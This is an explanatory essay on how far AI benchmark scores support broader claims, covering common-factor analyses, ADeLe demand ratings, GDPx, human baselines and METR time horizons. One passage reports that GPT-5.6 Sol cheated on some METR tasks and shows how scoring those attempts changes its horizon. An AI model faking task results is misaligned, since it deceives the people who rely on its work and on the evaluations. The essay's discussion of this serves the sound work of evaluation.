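Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised supposedly general benchmarks in 2021. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) cites their paper among several for the view that researchers should justify the link between a benchmark and an abstract ability as rigorously as psychologists do. But he offers a reason to hope that any one benchmark's flaws matter less than they seem to.

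### Scores that rise together

Kearns points out that we have many mathematics benchmarks, so an estimate based on all of them should be better than any single score. A mislabelled answer in one test is unlikely to favour the same model as a leaked question in another. (Averaging only removes flaws that differ, however. If every test consists of short questions with one right answer, so does the average.)

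The argument extends beyond mathematics, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise or fall together.) Zhu found an average of 0.79 on a more recent set of twelve benchmarks, and every pair was positively correlated. If all the scores reflect one underlying ability, a high mathematics score is also evidence of ability in law and programming.

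Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people over a century ago and developed *factor analysis* to study it. The method looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the scores rise together. With a single factor $g$, the score on test $i$ is

$$X_i = \lambda_i\, g + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{corr}(X_i, X_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

The scores and $g$ are each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test reflects the factor, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever affects that test alone. Suppose tests of mathematics, programming and law have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Mathematics and programming will then correlate at 0.72, mathematics and law at 0.63, and programming and law at 0.56. In practice, analysts estimate the loadings from the correlations. With more tests, they can also check whether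 one factor is enough. For example, if two programming tests correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, that suggests they share a second factor.

The calculation doesn't reveal what the factor is. Analysts choose the name, and "general intelligence" is only one possibility.

### Is the common factor just size?

In a school for children aged five to sixteen, height, vocabulary and arithmetic all rise together, because older children are taller and have learned more. Factor analysis would find a strong common factor, and height would load highly on it. The taller of two children from anywhere in the school usually knows more words, but height would be almost useless for predicting vocabulary within a single class.

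Kearns argues that a model's size (its number of parameters) has a similar effect on benchmark scores. He applied ordinary factor analysis to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found a single factor that closely followed size and accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

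The standard formula for the correlation between $x$ and $y$ after removing the effect of size $s$ shows how this can happen:

$$r_{xy \cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\, r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

If two tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.55 with size, their correlation after controlling for size is (0.64 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 0.48. This calculation is simpler than Kearns's adjustment, which fits a curve relating size to each score, but it shows that a fairly modest link with size is enough to produce the drop.

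Kearns then built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, and existing methods for predicting scores from size leave out measurement error. His model fitted the data better than factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. The model also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the size-based method did.

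A larger model can still be genuinely better at many things, just as an older child knows more. The common factor is therefore a good guide for choosing between a small model and a much larger one. It is a weaker guide for a buyer comparing three leading models of about the same size, who is like the teacher with a single class.

Correlations across models also don't show that raising one score will raise the others. Taller children tend to know more words, but mostly because they are older. When developers tuned coding models for SWE-bench, their scores rose by up to 33 points on that benchmark but hardly at all on other coding tasks.

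### A structural test and a predictive test disagree

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used the release date instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026, and the main tests used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve, including OpenAI's GDPval, are "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tool use. Zhu asked whether these four measure anything that the academic tests miss.

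The strongest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just under the 15 points Zhu had specified in advance.

In a structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They did not, since a single factor was enough for all twelve benchmarks under the rule Zhu had fixed beforehand.

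For the predictive test, Zhu held back each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using one general factor and then three. Using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The scores have a variance of about 1, so the improvement is roughly 4% of the error from always guessing the average. Three factors predicted better with the simpler, linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

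The two results are compatible. Suppose two models have the same general score, but one is better with long documents. Knowing this would help predict their results on office tasks, and also on other tests with long documents, so the improved prediction needn't be evidence of a separate "professional ability". Zhu found that the three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. A single index number therefore loses some useful information, but a high score on an economic benchmark is poor evidence of a special ability to do paid work.

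The predictive test is also less demanding than it sounds, because Zhu predicted one leaderboard column from others that included the three remaining economic benchmarks. Some of the 96 configurations are the same model at different effort settings, which tends to make prediction easier. Nobody compared the scores with results from firms using the models.

### Does "common sense" carry over?

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether benchmark scores predict performance outside the benchmarks. They tested 23 open models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks. In WinoGrande, the model identifies which person or thing an ambiguous word refers to, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The other two cover social situations and the use of physical objects.

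The researchers then gave the same models eight more practical tasks that rely on unstated knowledge, such as recognising an indirect request. To test whether the common-sense scores improved predictions of performance on these tasks, they fitted a prediction rule to five families of models and applied it to the sixth. They first used only the models' size and their scores on three tests unrelated to common sense, then added the common-sense scores.

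| Task | Approximate number of items | Did common-sense scores improve the predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' false beliefs | 192 | Yes, consistently |
| Tracking physical events in a story | 100 | Yes, consistently |
| What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Yes, though less strongly |
| What a speaker implies | 121 | Only on some measures |
| Indirect requests | 64 | Only on some measures |
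| Timing in conversations | 60 | Only on some measures |
| A speaker's emotion | 31 | Poor predictions |
| Sarcasm | 100 | Poor predictions |

Gevers and Daelemans found little sign that the benchmark about social situations was the best predictor of performance on the social tasks, or that the one about physical objects was the best predictor of performance on the physical tasks. Both results would be expected if the benchmarks measured distinct kinds of common sense. A high score on the social benchmark is therefore weak evidence of social understanding in particular.

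Repairing the benchmarks didn't help much. Researchers, including Gevers, had already produced new versions of all four by rewriting questions or removing faulty ones. The four originals ranked models similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.92, compared with about 0.75 for the revised versions. Most of the revisions still ranked the models much as their originals did, and they were no better at predicting performance on the practical tasks. Removing ambiguous questions makes a test fairer without changing the kind of questions it contains.

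Some of the poor predictions may be due to chance. The emotion task has only 31 items, so a model that is right half the time could easily score anywhere from 35% to 65%. Even a perfect measure of ability would predict such scores badly. Chance is a weaker explanation for the sarcasm task, which has about 100 items.

The practical tasks were also less realistic than their name suggests, because Gevers and Daelemans made them all multiple-choice to keep the comparison uniform. They recorded which answer each model gave the highest probability. Because the benchmarks share this format, they probably predict results on these tasks better than they would predict performance in a real conversation. The models are also fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current leading models.

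### Rating what each question demands

A different approach is to describe each question by the abilities it requires. ADeLe ("AI evaluation with demand levels") rates each question on 18 scales, including kinds of reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences. The ADeLe Team published the method in *Nature* in 2026 and thinks it avoids a basic weakness of factor analysis.

Factor analysis can find only abilities on which models differ, so an ability that all the models in a study have, or that none of them has, won't appear as a factor. The results may therefore change when the models do, and studies of language models have found one, two or three factors. The ADeLe Team also considers it inconsistent to believe that models have only a few underlying abilities and yet have uneven, "jagged" performance. This argument is less convincing, since models can still have large gaps on particular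 tasks when one factor explains three quarters of the shared variance.

ADeLe uses written guidelines, developed with experts, to rate how much of each ability a question demands. Testers give a model many rated questions and build an ability profile from how its success rate falls as each demand rises. To predict how the model will do on a new question, they rate the question's demands and compare them with the profile.

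Take an imaginary model with level 4 in logical reasoning, level 3 in legal knowledge and level 4 in handling long tasks. Suppose its chance of success depends only on the ability where it has the smallest margin $m$ over what the question demands, so that

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

| Question | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | Length demand | Smallest margin | Predicted chance | Actual result |
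|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | Right |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 73% | Right |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | Wrong |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 27% | Right |
| E | 3 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 12% | Wrong |

C and E need different remedies. On C the model is at the limit of its reasoning, while on E the reasoning is easy and the task is too long, so splitting it up might help. An overall score of three out of five would hide that difference. (The real method uses all 18 ratings and fits its predictions to a model's past results, so it isn't tied to a fixed rule like this one.)

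The ADeLe Team measures accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The example's three successes and two failures make six pairs. The prediction puts the success higher in five of them, all except the pair D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The real results are close to this. Across 15 models, the AUROC averaged 0.82 on new questions from tasks in the method's training data, ranging from 0.78 for the old model Davinci-002 to 0.88 for GPT-4o. On tasks outside that data, the average was 0.80, and GPT-4o's figure fell only to 0.85. This small drop is good evidence that the ratings capture something more general than the peculiarities of particular benchmarks.

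AUROC measures only how well the predictions are ranked. Halving every predicted chance in the table would make the predictions far too pessimistic but leave the AUROC at 0.83. A firm that wants to know how many of its memos will be wrong needs accurate percentages. The ADeLe Team first released its results as a preprint in March 2025 and acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

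The same ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand, and scored each match as a percentage. SciBench scored highest, at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the LSAT (the American law school entrance exam) and one called "Reasoning".

Answering the questions in a benchmark with a zero may still require reasoning. The percentage appears to be the number of abilities on both lists divided by the number on either, so it depends on how the team decides that a benchmark "measures" an ability. It also falls when a benchmark requires abilities it doesn't mention, which is a milder fault than failing to measure the ability it names. Other researchers with different scales could get different percentages. Still, the zeros are a good reason to look at a benchmark's questions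 before repeating its name in a claim.

### Long assignments in valuable fields

Most of these studies compare short tests with other short tests. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which consists of long assignments meant to resemble professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) write that the assignments cover 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable: chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, software engineering, AI alignment and the improvement of AI systems by AI. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

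Fourteen specialist companies supplied the 206 tasks. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. A model normally gets up to eight hours per task and tries each task three times. The score is its average success rate per attempt, with every field weighted equally.

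At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website. By 26 November, newer models had scored higher, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

The companies that lead on general indexes also lead here, which fits the idea of a common factor. But a common factor shows which models are better than others, not whether any of them is good enough. Opus 5.5 failed about seven eighths of these assignments, which would be hard to guess from knowing only that it was among the best models in the world.

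The overall ranking was also a poor guide to individual fields. At launch, Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra at materials science and AI self-improvement, and Gemini 4 Carbon at biology and software engineering. A software firm that picked the overall leader would not have had the best model for its work, though Carbon's lead in software engineering was small.

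### What the zeros in finance and law mean

Kan and colleagues say that "basically every model scores exactly 0" in finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

GDPx marks these two fields as all or nothing by default, so almost complete work gets the same score as no work. The benchmark *DeepFinance* (2026) gives partial credit instead. Its 21 private equity and investment banking tasks take a professional an average of 27 hours each. Experts wrote an average of 84 marking criteria per task, and GPT-6 Astra met 57.6% of the criteria.

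The two benchmarks use different tasks, but much of the contrast could come from how they are marked. If a model had a 99% chance of meeting each of 84 independent criteria, it would meet all of them only 43% of the time. At 57.6% per criterion, it would almost never meet them all. Real criteria aren't independent, but a model can do a good deal of useful work and still score zero.

Whether the zero or the 57.6% is more informative depends on who will use the work. An investor who wants to act on the file without checking it should care about complete success. An analyst who will check everything may find a partly correct draft useful, depending on where the errors are. DeepFinance found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs or find important evidence without acting on it, and these mistakes are hard to spot in a tidy spreadsheet.

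Refusals also affect the scores, because some models' safety filters block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. Tamindir reports that with those three fields left out, GPT-6 Astra ranked first at launch instead of Opus 5.5. Kan and colleagues think either ranking is defensible, depending on whether the claim is about the filtered product or the model itself.

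The test is also small, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. One task is worth about half a point of the overall score, so the gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon is roughly two tasks. A model that failed all 19 law tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 15% on tasks of that kind. The builders also wanted tasks that were very hard for current models, so the average score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle an ordinary week's work in a law firm.

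GDPx looks more like real work than an exam does, but it still needs evidence that its scores predict performance on the job. At launch, SemiAnalysis said it was pleased that the ranking matched its own impression of the models. When many users later praised Gemini 4 Neon, which came sixth, the firm replied that their opinions reflected how pleasant a model is to work with and that they weren't giving it hard enough problems. That may be true, but impressions can't count as evidence only when they agree with the ranking. A better check would be to have several companies use the models for a few months and see whether the higher-ranked models produce more work that the companies accept.

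A buyer can run a small version of that check. Under30CEO recommends giving each supplier five real tasks from the business, with the same messy files a new employee would get. The tasks are well chosen, but five is too few. A model that succeeds half the time would match or beat one that succeeds 80% of the time in about a quarter of five-task trials. With 40 tasks, that would happen less than once in a hundred trials.

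## Comparing a system with people on equal terms

A score of 19% on long professional assignments means little to someone who doesn't know how many of them a professional would finish in the same eight hours. Because comparisons with people make scores easier to interpret, developers like to call their models "human-level", "expert-level" or "superhuman". These labels depend on a *human baseline*, the measured results of people on the same tasks, but researchers often measure the people less carefully than the system. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that critics have examined AI's results sceptically but have rarely asked how the human results were selected and scored. It also warns of "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging non-humans by an inflated idea of what people can do.

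### Which people, and under what conditions?

A claim of "human-level" performance needs to specify a group of people and a standard within that group, such as the median. Matching the median adult at translating Japanese contracts isn't much of an achievement, because most adults can't do it at all.

A claim of "expert-level" performance also needs evidence that the experts are good at the particular task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. If a job took the contractors ten hours, a model that finished it in five would be twice as fast as the contractors but would take at least two and a half times as long as the maintainers.

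"Superhuman" is a claim about the best people, and a random sample can't establish it. Suppose a model beats all 30 programmers in a random sample. If a share $q$ of all programmers could beat the model, the chance of picking none of them is $(1-q)^{30}$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

Nearly one programmer in ten might still be better than the model. It is more informative to recruit the strongest people available, as DeepMind did when AlphaStar played professionals.

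The conditions matter as much as the choice of people, and each of them can favour either side.

| Condition | Can favour the system | Can favour the people |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Testers recruit whoever is available | Testers leave out everyone who failed |
| Pay | A flat fee gives people no reason to try hard | A large prize goes to the best result |
| Time | People barely have time to read the files | People get days, while the model has a tight token limit |
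| Tools | The model can run code and people can't | People can search the web and the model can't |
| Practice | The model has trained on similar questions | The people have done the same job for years |
| Attempts | The model's best answer of several counts | People can correct their answers after feedback |

ARC-AGI-3's human testers, for example, earned nothing extra for saving moves, although moves were what the benchmark counted.

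### Testing people properly

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples of weak human baselines. One study claimed that a program classified images better than humans, but tested only one person. Reports that models outperform people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, left out basic facts such as how many people took part or how much their scores varied.

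Testing one person is risky even when that person is typical of the group. Suppose people average 90% on a labelling test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model scores 92%. About a third of people would beat the model, so a study with one participant has about a one-in-three chance of wrongly finding that people do better. With 25 participants, their average score has a standard error of 1 point, and the chance falls to about 2%.

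Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and the system the same test items, or closely matched ones if that isn't possible. The participants should have the level of expertise the claim refers to, and shouldn't belong to the research team. A small pilot can show whether the instructions are clear and the pay is fair. Researchers should also randomise the order of the items, check that people are paying attention, and report how much the participants differed. People tire during a long session and programs don't. Most studies should try to remove this difference, but a study of tiring work should leave it in.

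For tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) turns similar advice into a reporting standard. A developer should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. If there was no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

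Cowley and colleagues don't count how often studies meet their recommendations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found "noticeable differences". That is some evidence that practice falls short, but the sample is small and the finding covers the whole standard, not just human baselines.

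### Limits that have nothing to do with the skill

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes *competence*, what someone or something knows, from *performance*, what they do when tested. He gives the example of babies, who stare longer at an object that appears to float in mid-air, as if surprised, which suggests they know that things fall. A baby who keeps dropping a favourite toy may know this too, but lack the hand control to hold on to it. Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines often mistake a difference in performance for a difference in competence.

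Sometimes the test puts the machine at a disadvantage. Image-recognition programs have confidently labelled meaningless patterns of bars and swirls as a "crossword puzzle". A person would just describe the bars, but these programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "school bus" and "bagel". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, people picked the program's label more often than chance. At least some of the strangeness of the programs' answers therefore came from the fixed list.

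Other tests put the person at a disadvantage. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a program call it a dog, while people notice nothing. The screen and the eye may have lost those changes before the mind could process them, so the test doesn't show that the human mind can't use the patterns the program has found. Elsayed and colleagues passed images through a simulated retina before giving them to programs, then searched for changes that still fooled the programs. The altered cats had visibly dog-like features. People who saw them briefly also tended to call them dogs, so the eye's limits had been keeping people from making the same mistake.

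The distinction could become an excuse, because one can blame almost any failure on some limit unrelated to the skill. Firestone suggests removing the suspected limit and testing again. For example, chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead. He learned some words but not the grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the competence.

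The same approach can confirm a weakness in a machine. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether one shape enclosed another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Since they managed other relations in the same kind of picture, the format probably wasn't the obstacle. (These networks are much older than today's models.)

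Which of the two matters depends on the claim. If a firm's software forces a model to choose from a fixed list, the firm will get the crossword answer, whatever the model might have answered without the list. A researcher who wants to know what the model can recognise should test it without the list.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. Its *50% time horizon* is the task length, on that measure, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time.

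Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks that ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. In one three-second task, people identified which of four files was a script. Skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that three people complete in one, two and four hours counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

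The averages leave out people who failed, and only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks may therefore be about as reliable as the professionals METR hired.

The researchers then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h_{50} - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

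Here $t$ is the length of the task and $h_{50}$ is the model's time horizon. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h_{50}$, the fraction is 1/2, as the definition requires.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives

$$1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta} = 1.25, \qquad (t/h_{50})^{\beta} = \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad h_{80} = h_{50} \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

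A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$ would succeed 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to $\beta$ between about 0.77 and 1.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which for this model would be only 73 seconds. But METR doesn't report such figures. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result a great deal.

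### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work on its own. The model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. A provider could double a model's speed without changing its horizon, as long as the answers stayed the same.

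A long list of short tasks does not count as a long task. According to METR, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

The 50% success rate also averages over large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench were split in much the same way.

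METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole. A two-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore poor evidence that a system can do two hours of a lawyer's or manager's work.

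Even for programming, the human time is how long someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, would take. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix issues in its code, and the AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon measured against freelancers would be 7 to 24 minutes measured against people who know the code. The test used few issues, so the ratio could be quite different elsewhere.

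Comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's time horizon. If METR chose tasks that were easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the order of the models and the rate of progress would change much less. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, than in any single model's horizon.

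### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest ones, its fitted curve reaches 50% success at a task length beyond theirs, where there is little or no data to locate that point. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also doesn't measure every release. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

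The following month, METR (2026) ran into a further problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is over five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these values robust.

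Counting cheating as failure best suits a claim that the model will do the work as asked, since a customer who wants a working program gains nothing from a faked result. But it may understate what Sol could do honestly, because an attempt in which it cheated is little evidence of whether it could have solved the task. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Anyone reporting Sol's horizon should at least state which rule they used, and "about 11 hours" without the rule and the interval would suggest far more precision than METR had.

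### A forty-fold difference from the choice of solvers

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) applied METR's method to mathematics. Project Euler is a website that publishes problems combining mathematics and programming, each with a single number as its answer. It records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer, and lists the fastest users. The study used 50 problems from May 2025 to April 2026 and 3,840 attempts by AI systems.

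The length of a problem was normally defined as the average time of its five fastest solvers. The 50% horizons were then recalculated using different numbers of solvers.

| Solvers included | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
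| Fastest 20 | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 107.1 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

GPT-5.4's horizon rises forty-fold from the top row to the bottom, although its answers are the same in every row. The choice of solvers also affects the ranking, with Gemini overtaking Opus once the baseline includes 20 people. The gaps between these two models are small compared with the uncertainty, so neither ranking is reliable.

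The 107 hours come mostly from how the site records time. Its clock starts when a problem appears, so someone who opens the problem two days later and solves it in an hour gets a time of 49 hours. Taking only the fastest solvers avoids most of these delays, but it compares the model with whoever was quickest on each problem, a standard few individual experts could match across all 50. Holmes and Schmitt regard using the fastest five as a compromise and think horizons measured against a fixed group of qualified solvers would probably be longer. Some of the quickest people may also have used AI, in which case the baseline isn't purely human.

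People and models also worked under different rules. People raced to be first and could keep submitting answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, until the site accepted one. In the standard tests, a model could run code up to 200 times per attempt, but it gave one final answer without learning whether it was right, and got no credit for speed.

One of the study's findings depends much less on which people count. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that the work a machine needs grows faster with difficulty than the work a person needs. Holmes and Schmitt tested this with

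$$t_{\text{machine}} = a \, t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

where $t_{\text{machine}}$ is the number of tokens a model uses per correct answer. Gowers's suggestion implies that $b$ is above 1, but it was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems they could analyse. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that takes people ten times as long costs about 4.4 times as many tokens. Using anything from one solver to fifty moved GPT-5.4's value only between 0.67 and 0.47. The calculation covers only problems that a model solved at least half the time, however, so it doesn't show how the work grows on problems the models usually fail.

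### Fifty submissions against one

In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. They used three tasks from past contests and ran the model 81 times on each, with nine prompts. They list how the model's conditions differed from the contestants'.

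| | Contestants | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five hours for three tasks | One response |
| Submissions per task | Up to 50 | One |
| Feedback | Results after each submission | None |
| Score | Best result on each part of the task, added together | Result of the single submission |

The scoring rule alone can make a large difference. Suppose one program earns 20 points, all on the first part of a task, and another earns 30, all on the second. A contestant who submitted both would get 50 points, but a model that wrote the same two programs in separate runs would average 25.

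The average contestant scored between 37 and 38 out of 100 on each of the three tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 67 on the 2022 task, 31 on the 2024 task and 25 on the 2025 task. Someone who tested only one task could therefore have reported that the model was far better or far worse than the average contestant, depending on the task.

GPT-5.5 had a possible advantage over the contestants, because all three tasks and published solutions to them were available before its training data ended. Its scores were highest on the oldest task, whose solutions had had the longest time to spread, but three tasks are too few to tell whether this was the reason.

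The results also depended on the prompt. Averaged over all nine prompts, GPT-5.5 scored below the gold medallists on every task, but with its best prompt it averaged 79 on the 2022 task, slightly above their average of 77. The choice of prompt could therefore easily change the headline result. The 79 isn't strong evidence that the model reached gold-medal level, because picking the best of nine prompts after seeing the results inflates its score.

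Alarifi and Alam note that OpenAI reported a gold-medal performance at the 2024 contest for o3, an older model. GPT-5.5's low score on the 2024 task may therefore be due more to the single submission and medium reasoning effort than to a lack of ability. However, a medal depends on all the tasks in a contest, and o3 may have done badly on this one. Alarifi and Alam suggest letting the model see its results and resubmit, as the contestants could, and using tasks released after its training data ends.

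## Writing the claim so that it matches the evidence

One score can strongly support a narrow claim but barely support a broad one. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's perfect score on the Korean entrance exam could lead to claims at four levels of breadth.

| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| These items | Opus 5.5 answered these 74 questions correctly | A correct answer key and an accurate record of the test |
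| Items of this kind | It will get nearly all CSAT mathematics and English reading questions right | Enough questions, typical of their kind, that the model hasn't seen |
| The ability | It is as good at mathematics as the best students | Good results on varied mathematical tasks, and checks that recall or some other skill doesn't explain them |
| The job | It can tutor students for the exam | Trials showing that students who use it improve more than similar students who don't |

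In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a *criterion*, which testers can measure directly, from a *construct*, an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning, which they can't. The evidence testers need depends on what they claim. If they measure what the claim is about, they mainly need to show that the test covers the relevant material and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about a different criterion, they also need evidence that the measured criterion predicts it.

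A claim about a construct requires more evidence. The parts of the test should relate to each other as a theory of the ability would predict, and scores should rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability. They should also be distinguishable from scores on tests of something else, such as memorisation.

A claim that a model can do a job doesn't have to rest on a claim about an ability, even though claims about jobs sound the most ambitious. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if olympiad scores reliably predicted university linear algebra scores, they would be a valid basis for that prediction even if nobody could agree on what "mathematical reasoning" is. A trial with students could likewise show that Opus 5.5 is a good tutor before anyone has settled whether it understands mathematics.

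A test's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Their main example is GPQA, the multiple-choice science test behind Anthropic's "graduate-level reasoning" label. Experts wrote its questions, so a high score is good evidence that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Before claiming that the model can answer scientific questions in general, one would want to know whether GPQA scores predict results on real graduate exams. Claiming that it can reason would require separating reasoning from knowledge of the facts.

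Using GPQA to claim that a model can diagnose patients requires even more assumptions. The score would have to be evidence of scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning would have to carry over to medical reasoning, and medical reasoning would have to produce correct diagnoses. Testing the model on diagnoses would avoid most of these assumptions.

### Olympiad problems and mathematical reasoning

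Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on the same work, reduces the method to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? For example, accurate arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not that it is intelligent.

The guide's harder example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Suppose a model accurately solves a set of olympiad problems. Stanford HAI warns against concluding that it can reason about mathematics at the level of a human expert, because such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking).

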